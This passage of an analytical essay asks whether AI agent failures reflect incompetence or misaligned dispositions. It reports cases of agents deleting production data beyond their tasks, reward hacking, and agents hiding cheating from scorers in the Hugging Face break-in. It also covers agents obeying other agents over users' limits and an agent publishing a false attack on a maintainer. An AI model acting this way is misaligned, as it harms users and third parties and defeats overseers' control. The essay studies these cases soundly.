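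All of A's error is bias, because its results never change. B passes each test in 80% of its attempts, so its average result on each is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of perfect. Its squared bias is therefore 0.2² = 0.04, and the remaining 0.16 of its error is variance.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which always fails the same test | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
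| B, whose failures move around | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

A seems to have misunderstood something, while B seems to know how to do everything the repair needs but to be unable to do it reliably. Another attempt would not help A but might well help B, if the first attempt has done no damage.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a different formula, based on the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. In this formula, bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average distance between that average prediction and the predictions from individual runs. They measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. Two alternative formulas gave similar results.

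### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The researchers tested three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, along with the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included SWE-bench, difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers could measure only how much the replies varied in meaning, because they couldn't calculate bias without a correct answer.

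The questions were sorted into groups by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or how many actions it took, and the score was calculated for each group. On every task and for every frontier model, errors were less consistent when the model reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could produce this pattern. To check, the researchers split each model's runs on the same question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent, though about as accurate. When the researchers instead allowed models to think for longer by giving them a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

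Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent can rarely use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they may have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

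In a summary they later revised, Hägele and colleagues write that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They suggest that small variations accumulate when nothing corrects them, which would explain why errors become less consistent over a long task, but they did not test this explanation.

### How far the result goes

These results are for models from the summer of 2025, and developers have since released several generations, including the Claude Opus 4.6 that deleted PocketOS's data. Newer models may be better at correcting themselves partway through a task, which would weaken the pattern. The code and data are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests on current models. The closest thing to a replication that Hägele and colleagues cite is a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues, who found that artificially lengthening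 a model's reasoning made its outputs more variable. The machine-learning conference ICLR lists *The Hot Mess of AI* among its posters for 2026, but acceptance does not show that the results hold for other models.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation with run length but explains it differently. On many questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can support nearly any. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers whatever model produced them. Comparing runs on the same question does not rule this out. The objection is weaker for SWE-bench, where an agent has to produce working code, but more steps could still lead to more kinds of partial repair.

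In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects to the paper's use of the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never makes mistakes, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. He thinks that the study could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with task length, but that its conclusions about future AI systems don't follow.

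Replies from the paper's side, posted under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, concede part of this. One suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another apologises for sloppy passages in the blog post and announces a revision, but maintains that the relationship with task length is "extremely robust".

RobertM notes that small models in the exercise with the mathematical surface consistently missed their target because they were too weak to reach it, and that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. The reply is that a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way, and that a lack of ability can cause one. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that high bias can come from either inability or inclination, so the measure does not separate competence failures from disposition failures.

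### Inconsistent behaviour and unskilled behaviour

High variance is no better at separating competence failures from disposition failures. Suppose an agent runs a task ten times and passes if it leaves a protected table alone. It passes seven times. In the other three runs, it repeats the rule against touching the table in its chain of thought and then deletes the table. The error is 0.3, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so the error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is 0.7. By this measure the agent's failures are mostly incoherent, but in all three it clearly knew the rule and disregarded it.

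With only one pass-or-fail outcome, the score equals the proportion of runs the agent passes. If that proportion is *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance divided by the error is *p*. An agent that broke the rule in one run out of a hundred would score 0.99. Rare failures therefore look incoherent whatever their cause, and a disposition to disregard instructions may well cause failures only rarely.

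The seven good runs may even count against the competence explanation. If the agent left the table alone because of the rule, it could understand and follow the rule, and the three bad runs need another explanation. It might instead have left the table alone by luck, because those repairs never involved it. The score is the same either way, so only the transcripts would show which it was.

Consistent failure can also come from a lack of competence. An agent that learned an outdated meaning of a command will make the same mistake every time it uses that command. Its error-incoherence is 0, the score that Hägele and colleagues associate with the systematic pursuit of a wrong goal, but a line in the documentation would correct the mistake.

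*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to sort such cases. Researchers would take failed runs and repeat the relevant instruction immediately before the harmful action. If the agent then behaves well, it had lost track of the instruction. They would also give the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information before it acts. If it asks and then avoids the harm, it could recognise the danger but had not looked for it. Only failures that persist after both changes would point to a fault in the model's values.

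The post predicts that lost context will account for most of the inconsistency, though it has no results to support this. Yue's agent would be a good example if she is right about the compaction. But moving an instruction to the end of the text also makes it more prominent. A model that still had the instruction but gave it too little weight might improve as much as one that had lost it, so an improvement would not prove that the original failure was one of competence.

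### Hallucination and the habit of guessing

Models also hallucinate, which means they confidently state invented facts. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that this is a tendency learned in training, though it looks like the plainest kind of incompetence. Suppose training gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it learns to guess. If the model lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.125 points on average, and admitting ignorance would score higher.

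The essay makes the same argument about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering users. Models can disagree with people, but the people who rate their answers in training tend to prefer agreement. Coding agents likewise learn to make the tests pass, which is not always what the user wants. Hägele and colleagues think the training targets for their own tasks were sound, but they also worry that a capable model's errors could come mostly from consistently pursuing a poorly chosen target. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

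The best reply is that training produces everything a model does, including its arithmetic mistakes, so a mistake isn't a disposition failure just because it comes from training. It also matters whether the model could tell it was guessing. The essay says it can, because the internal patterns associated with lying also appear when models hallucinate. The argument is strong if that is true of most hallucinations, but the essay doesn't examine how general the finding is.

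A more direct test would be to tell a model that wrong answers will be penalized more than blanks. If it then left blank mainly the questions it would have got wrong, it could tell when it was guessing, and its earlier guesses would reflect a tendency to guess. Random blanks would mean that it could not tell, which is a lack of ability. The tendency and the lack of ability probably both contribute. Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models for the probability that each answer was correct, which let them express doubt, and the models' errors still varied from run to run. This suggests their judgment is unstable, although a habit of overconfidence could also distort the probabilities they report.

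Hallucination also exposes a weakness in reasoning from variance, because the result depends on which outcome the researcher measures. Suppose a model invents a different date for the same event in each of ten runs. The dates vary, but if the researcher records only whether the model admitted that it did not know, all ten runs show the same failure and the variance is zero.

The same is true of an agent that guesses which system a command will affect. It may destroy live data in one run and nothing important in the next, so its results will look like accidents. But it may still fail to check in every run, and if it could tell it was guessing, ignorance does not explain that failure.

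## The case for missing safeguards

An agent that guesses which system its command will affect can destroy live data only if it has access to that data. Replit's agent did development work on a live database, and PocketOS's agent found a token that gave it access to a whole account. People who blame the deployment argue that any human or machine with the same access would eventually have done the damage, so it hardly matters why a particular agent did.

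Simple arithmetic supports the "sooner or later". Suppose that in each working session an actor has a probability *p* of sending a destructive command to the wrong system, and that nothing stands in the way. Over *n* sessions:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of a destructive deletion in one session, *p*, is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one over 1,000 sessions is about 63%. For an actor ten times as careful, the chance is about 10% over 1,000 sessions and reaches 63% after 10,000. More care delays the loss, but a credential without permission to delete prevents it. Agents also work faster than people, so they reach a given number of sessions sooner.

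Steve Jones, who writes about managing databases, makes a similar argument about PocketOS in Voice of the DBA's *Limit the Blast Radius*. In his view, people left the hole in the system, and the agent then failed to double-check, as people often do. Companies already give their staff separate roles to limit the "blast radius", the amount of damage one mistake can do. Jones thinks agents need separate roles too, because they are faster than people but not necessarily better.

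### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email lures the reader to a harmful web page or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model is never shown, so the only way to make it refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

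The same request can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on facts that the model doesn't have and that an adversary can withhold. Better training can't supply those facts, so the model will refuse some innocent requests and grant some malicious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

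In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that giving the model more context would make matters worse. To judge a user's intentions well, a model might need extensive access to that person's private information. That access would violate the principle of least privilege, the basis of permission scoping, and give attackers a new way to steal the information.

Safety engineers in other fields already think this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, and calls this "downstream" safety. Most safety work on large language models is "upstream", meaning it assesses what a model can do in general, such as evade human control.

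The argument partly applies to agents. A reset command that is harmless on a test database is ruinous on a live one, and it may look identical in both cases. If a settings file gives the wrong address, an agent can't discover the error by reading the file more carefully. It may have to check the live system, which requires access to it.

But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the 2024 essay mainly about misuse. They say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, which they don't analyse in full. One reason it is weaker there is that a phisher hides an email's purpose from the model, whereas nobody was hiding anything from PocketOS's agent. It could have stopped and asked Crane what the volume held. An agent with tools can often look for missing context, which a model writing a single email has little chance to do, and models may differ in how readily they look.

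The argument also concerns harm, and agents with the same safeguards can still differ in how disposed they are to cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this. They say they are not against alignment, credit it with reducing harmful and biased outputs, and assign the main responsibility for preventing accidents to both developers and deployers.

### GitLab's deletion in 2017

Long before coding agents existed, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted its production database by hand. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives the company's own account. (A postmortem is a written analysis of what went wrong and what will change as a result.)

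GitLab.com ran on a primary database, with a secondary on standby as a continuously updated copy. On the evening of 31 January, heavy load broke the copying, and engineers had to rebuild the secondary manually. They had to empty its data directory, then run a program to copy everything from the primary. The program appeared to hang and gave no useful message. It was designed to wait silently until the primary began sending data, but neither GitLab's internal instructions nor the program's official documentation made this clear. An engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and tried to empty the directory again, but ran the command on the primary. The engineer noticed and stopped it a second or two later, after it had removed around 300 GB of data.

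GitLab had four ways to recover, on paper:

- **The secondary.** Engineers had already emptied it as part of the repair.
- **Daily backups.** The storage folder for them was empty. The backup program was an older version than the database and had been failing with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked the right authentication.
- **Disk snapshots from the cloud provider.** GitLab had not turned these on for its database servers, because it assumed that the other methods were enough.
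- **Snapshots for the staging system.** GitLab made these to supply test data and did not intend them for disaster recovery.

GitLab restored the database using the last of these. The scheduled snapshot was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer had happened to take another one about six hours before the deletion, to get fresh data for a test. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the staging disks were slow. GitLab permanently lost the database changes made after that snapshot, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

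This is strong evidence that a skilled person with ordinary intentions can do what the agents did. The engineer was wrong about which machine the command would affect, and PocketOS's agent said it had made a similar mistake about its volume. Both were trying to get past a technical obstacle, and neither checked the target first.

GitLab's engineer was authorised to empty the secondary's directory as part of the repair, but did it on the wrong machine. Nobody had asked PocketOS's agent to delete any storage, and it went looking for a credential to do so. GitLab's accident is therefore a close human parallel for the agent's wrong guess about the target, but not for its decision to delete.

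### Why blameless postmortems look past the person

GitLab investigated with the "5 Whys", a technique of asking why something happened, then why that happened, and so on. The site went down because someone had emptied the wrong directory. That happened because the copying had stopped and the repair was manual and badly documented. The copying had stopped because of a surge in load, partly from spam and partly from an automatic job deleting a GitLab employee's account. The job was running because a troll had reported the employee for abuse, and GitLab's system for handling reports made it too easy to overlook who had been reported.

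The postmortem does not name the engineer who typed the command. The engineer had voluntarily put their name in the notes that GitLab made public during the outage, but the company said it would remove names in future. Its planned repairs included hourly snapshots, a clearer display of which server an engineer is using, and making someone responsible for keeping data safe, since nobody had been responsible for testing the backups. GitLab did not focus on banning dangerous commands, because a ban on one command would leave many other ways to lose data.

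Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company learns from its outages, explains why Google writes "blameless" postmortems. These describe the actions that led to a failure but assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted properly on the information they had. Google traces the practice to healthcare and aviation and gives two main reasons for it. People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, which stops others from learning about them. Also, a company can't "fix" people, but it can fix the systems that gave them wrong or incomplete information.

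Neither reason applies neatly to a language model. An agent has no job to lose, so sparing it from blame does nothing to encourage candour, though the engineers who deployed it may still need that protection. More importantly, a developer can change a model by retraining it, even if the results are uncertain. Investigators also cannot discover a disposition failure if they assume from the start that the agent tends to act properly on the information it has. That assumption of good intentions is reasonable for colleagues whom a company has interviewed, hired and worked with for years, but for an agent it is the point in dispute.

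Still, most investigators can't fix a model, just as Google can't fix its staff. PocketOS could not retrain Claude. It could choose another model, but it would know little about how that one behaved under the same conditions. It therefore makes sense for firms that use agents to concentrate on the token and the backups, even if the model was at fault. The model's developer can retrain it, so the developer should also investigate the model's behavior.

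### The 13-hour AWS outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report on an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

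In a published rebuttal, Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said any other developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

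The newspaper's sources also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Changes like these normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access.

The employee spoke of outages in the plural because the Financial Times had reported a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but did not deny that the event had happened. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

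Both sides' accounts therefore support the view that safeguards failed in December, but they leave open whether Kiro also behaved badly. Deleting and recreating an environment is a routine repair in cloud computing, where engineers often keep a stored description from which they can rebuild a system quickly. Kiro made an honest mistake if it had good grounds to think the environment was disposable, but its decision is much harder to defend if it could see that customers were using the environment and that rebuilding it would take hours. The Financial Times mentions an internal postmortem that might settle this, but Amazon does not seem to have published it.

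### One backup, two kinds of mistake

Recent, working backups stored somewhere safe would have limited the damage at both GitLab and PocketOS. But GitLab's engineer made a mistake during an authorised repair, while PocketOS's agent went beyond its task, so we can't infer how either behaved from the safeguard that would have helped.

Defenders of the safeguards view can accept this but say it matters little. A car rental firm's customers don't care why its records disappeared. A firm can also set up a backup far sooner than a developer can retrain a model. GitLab's postmortem says that in an ideal environment people can make mistakes and recover from them quickly, and such an environment would protect against careless agents as well as mistaken ones.

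This is good advice for a firm deciding what to do first. But GitLab also shows that safeguards can fail unnoticed. It was a software company with technically expert staff, and it believed it had several working recovery methods, but it did not discover they were useless until it needed them. A firm in that position unknowingly depends on the caution of whoever is typing. Even working backups can't undo some kinds of harm, such as an agent sending a customer list to a stranger.

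### What permissions assume

Showing that a person could have done the damage doesn't show that any actor would have. Gizmodo agreed with Amazon that a person could have made the same error as Kiro, but pointed out that no person did. It is more useful to compare how often people and agents make such errors. If engineers caused one serious outage every ten years and agents with the same access caused one a year, both would eventually do the damage, but replacing the agents with engineers would prevent nine outages out of ten. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures that would let others check.

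Permissions also depend on expectations about the people who hold them. Companies often give senior engineers more access than any single task requires because they expect an engineer to ask what an unfamiliar system is before deleting it, and because they can identify and dismiss one who doesn't. When AWS let its agents use their operators' permissions, it extended this trust to the agents. The permissions might have been acceptable for the engineer alone but too broad once Kiro could use them too.

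Huang describes a related gap, in which a user authorises a task, such as fixing a fault, but the agent chooses the operations that make it up. Amazon's engineers authorised Kiro to help with coding, but in Huang's view nobody authorised it to judge that deleting a production environment was the right solution. Asking the user to approve each operation may not close the gap, because even a record of forty-seven approvals may not show where the steps are leading. Huang therefore thinks investigators should ask what level of authority the person granted and whether the harm occurred at that level, rather than who gave the agent too much authority.

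The reply is that Amazon chose to trust the agent with that access. One of its own employees thought the outcome was foreseeable, and a company should not give an agent access that it can foresee the agent misusing. This is a fair criticism of Amazon, but anyone who makes it also concedes part of the case against the model, because the agent's likely behavior was part of what made the access unsafe. Calling the permissions too broad for an agent but acceptable for an engineer assumes a difference between the two.

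### Who benefits from blaming the user

Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer its diagnosis. GeekWire notes that Amazon sells agentic coding tools to AWS customers as well as using them itself, and blaming a misconfigured role protects those products. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership also pressed staff to use the tools, setting a goal of 80 percent weekly use and tracking adoption closely. The phrase "user error" directs attention to an employee who may only have been doing what management had encouraged.

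A second dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one lasting six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the phrase disappeared before the meeting. CNBC and the Financial Times both saw the original wording, according to Fortune (2026). CNBC also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had written that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

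Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and faulted its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread. That description is hard to accept, because the tool's bad advice was one of the causes, along with the outdated wiki and the systems that failed to contain the error.

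But a claim isn't false just because the speaker has a motive for making it. The Financial Times's sources, who had no obvious reason to protect Kiro, also described excessive permissions and missing reviews. Other diagnoses also benefit someone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it suits companies to treat safety as a property of the model, since they would then be liable only when the model's own guarantees failed. A customer who has lost data may prefer to blame the vendor rather than admit to having no recent backup. The most credible statements in these disputes are those that go against the speaker's own interests, such as Railway's admission that deletions through its API took effect immediately, or almost everything in GitLab's postmortem.

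GitLab also treated the human error as the start of its investigation, whereas Amazon's public explanation ends with the error. The next questions would be why the engineer's role had overly broad permissions, why Kiro could use them without a second person's approval, and why it chose to delete an environment that customers were using. The first two concern Amazon's safeguards, while answering the third would require a record of the information Kiro had when it made the decision.

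## The case for the model's dispositions

No public record shows what information Kiro had when it chose to delete a system that customers were using. Researchers have such records for some other incidents, including the agents' chains of thought. In many of those incidents, the agent wrote that an action was outside its task, or was wrong, and then took it.

A sentence like that is damning, but it doesn't establish a disposition failure on its own. The agent must also have been able to hold back, and a single case of an agent ignoring a warning might be a fluke.

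### METR's catalogue

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI agents, collects cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 in June 2026. METR started the collection for a report on the risks of the most advanced models and adds cases as it finds them.

Eighteen incidents come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating and, after a quick review, kept the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 24 incidents come from public documents that METR searched with a language-model agent. Of these, 21 appeared in Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) and three in an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 happened during real use. Companies shared the last two incidents anonymously.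 METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR scores each incident on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each axis has four tiers, which depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the top tier, an agent would be resisting people who were actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, judging how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing and how hard the deception would have been to discover. Seven of the incidents it grades involve its own misbehaviour.

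In 25 of the 44 incidents, METR found both overreach and deception. The deception is evidence that the agent knew it had overreached, because an agent that misread its task has no obvious reason to hide what it did. The inference isn't certain, since a model that has learned to make its work look successful may also misreport an innocent mistake. In five incidents the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

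The collection cannot show what share of agent failures are deliberate, because METR includes an incident only if the agent's steps were clearly against the user's intention. If an agent repeated the GitLab engineer's mistake and emptied the wrong directory during an authorised repair, METR would have no reason to list it. Some of the judgments are also uncertain, and METR says that public accounts often contain too little detail to interpret easily. Even if METR misread half of its cases, the rest would show that agents sometimes knowingly overreach.

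### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

The fullest record of agents' motives comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

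In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a piece of software and a particular flaw in it, which it must use to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way, which they had not intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of those joined the attack.

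Most of the agents on the board had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents had plenty of evidence that the attack was unwanted. Under their instructions, they could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used another method. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue, noting that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Their search shows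 that such awareness was common, but it covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't say exactly how common.

There is also evidence that the agents could have held back. One agent proposed to the board that it email a dataset's owner to ask for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. A third had a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and decided on ethical grounds not to use it for that, though it carried on with the attack. A few agents refused to take part. These agents could recognise a limit and act on it, but most did not apply that restraint to the break-in itself.

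The apparent strength of the tendency depends on which agents one counts. Of 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, over 90% soon joined. But 700 agents are only a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Most of the others never found the board, so nobody knows how many would have joined if they had. The 533 were also a select group, since agents usually discovered the board while looking for ways to cheat. The figures support a strong tendency among persistent agents that had impossible tasks and were in contact with others already breaking the rules, but they are much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave when fixing an ordinary bug.

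Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
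| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, so the counts are rough. But nearly all the reasons concern getting a passing score, and none requires hostility towards Hugging Face. Agents also tried to hide their cheating, mostly from the automated scorer and only rarely, as far as the investigators could tell, from people.

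An agent with qualms could also have tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered this but none that tried. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one.

### What better knowledge would have changed

Mistakes also contributed to the attack. Within hours of the first message, agents had found a way to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. They hesitated to submit them because they had read that the scorer would check how they got the flag, but OpenAI's version made no such check. An agent that knew this could have submitted its flag on the first night and would have had little reason to attack anybody.

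More knowledge would probably have prevented the attack, but a competence failure also requires that the model would have acted well had it known, and these agents would have cheated. They were wrong about what they needed to steal, not about whether they were allowed to take it.

Telling the agents that their tasks were impossible would not have helped either. Many had already worked that out and gave it as one of their reasons for continuing.

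### OpenAI's four patterns

OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Its evidence comes partly from the July tests and partly from the models' training, which outside investigators did not examine.

OpenAI gives the most direct evidence for the pattern of reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the task's setup, copied the original, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no proper way to do it, so it gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. The reward in each case made similar behaviour more likely, and OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing increased during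 training that contributed to the main model in the attack.

OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to use the board. Persistence is usually desirable in an agent, but their training had apparently not taught them when to stop. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping safely.

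OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training. It teaches models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and some models learned to communicate without that tool. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The fourth pattern, adopting another agent's goals, is harder to classify. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. If the first agent could not tell a fellow agent's approval from a user's, that was a failure of competence. But it had just written down what the user had asked for, and the "GO" came from an agent with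 no more authority than it had. Biased reasoning, in which the agent accepts whatever permission lets it continue, seems the better explanation.

Redwood Research suggests that training models to work with helper agents may lead them to comply with other agents' requests in general, even when those agents are misbehaving. This also makes it harder to say whose disposition was at fault. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safety properties of individual agents often do not carry over to groups. An agent that would drop the idea of an attack if it were alone may go ahead when hundreds of others are already attacking. Its readiness to follow them is still a disposition of the model, but testing agents one at a time would miss it.

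OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The exact combination may be rare, but its parts were connected. Training had made the models persistent, and persistence on impossible tasks led them to the board. At least a fifth of the test consisted of tasks that no model had ever solved. Long, frustrating jobs with poorly specified ways to stop are common in ordinary work, even if most of them don't involve hacking tools.

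OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. The attacking agents had neither, and OpenAI was not monitoring chains of thought during their tests. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that much of the behaviour depends on the harness and instructions. It also gives another reason to think that models can refrain from such behaviour. Some agents could still misbehave after a drop of that size, and how many would depend on the starting rate and the number of agents. If half of 20,000 agents would misbehave without the harness and instructions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100.

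### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. They could read what the model had done, but they could not rerun it in the same situation with clearer instructions, or without the other agents, to see how its behavior changed.

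Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. OpenAI's account of training therefore has no independent check. OpenAI says it rewarded cheating, and this is more believable because admitting it goes against the company's interest, whereas describing the attack as an outlier does not.

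Many transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues say that these agents made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case the analysis played down a plainly malicious and deceptive act. This bias would make the attackers look better than they were, so it is not a reason to dismiss the evidence against them. But the investigators could not rule out that the analysis was deceptive, or biased in other ways they failed to notice.

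OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from chains of thought. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models.

Other evidence suggests the problem goes beyond a single research model. Anthropic's four incidents involved another company's models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions by agents running on models from both companies. But these cases come mainly from tests and do not establish that the models had the same motives.

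### An agent with a written persona

The Hugging Face agents took some of their direction from one another. In early 2026, an agent called crabby-rathbun attacked a person as a result of taking some of its direction from a file.

Scott Shambaugh maintains matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing scientific charts. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a change to the library's code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project restricts AI tools and reserves some easy tasks for new human contributors. The agent then published a blog post that shamed him and made false claims about him. According to *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?*, the agent's operator had neither asked for the post nor approved it. The operator later apologised and took the post down.

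OpenClaw agents read their persona and standing instructions from a file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it. It also included the line "Don't stand down". The essay argues that the agent followed these instructions. It uses distinctions from the philosopher Iason Gabriel to conclude that the agent was aligned with its operator's instructions, but not with his intentions or the interests of the people affected.

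That analysis explains a lot, but it understates the model's role, because an instruction that permits an action doesn't fully explain why the agent took it. The file instructed the agent to push back if it was right. It contained no instruction to write about a named person or make things up. A junior programmer given the same advice by a manager would probably have argued with Shambaugh in the comments, and the agent could have followed the file with many responses milder than a public attack.

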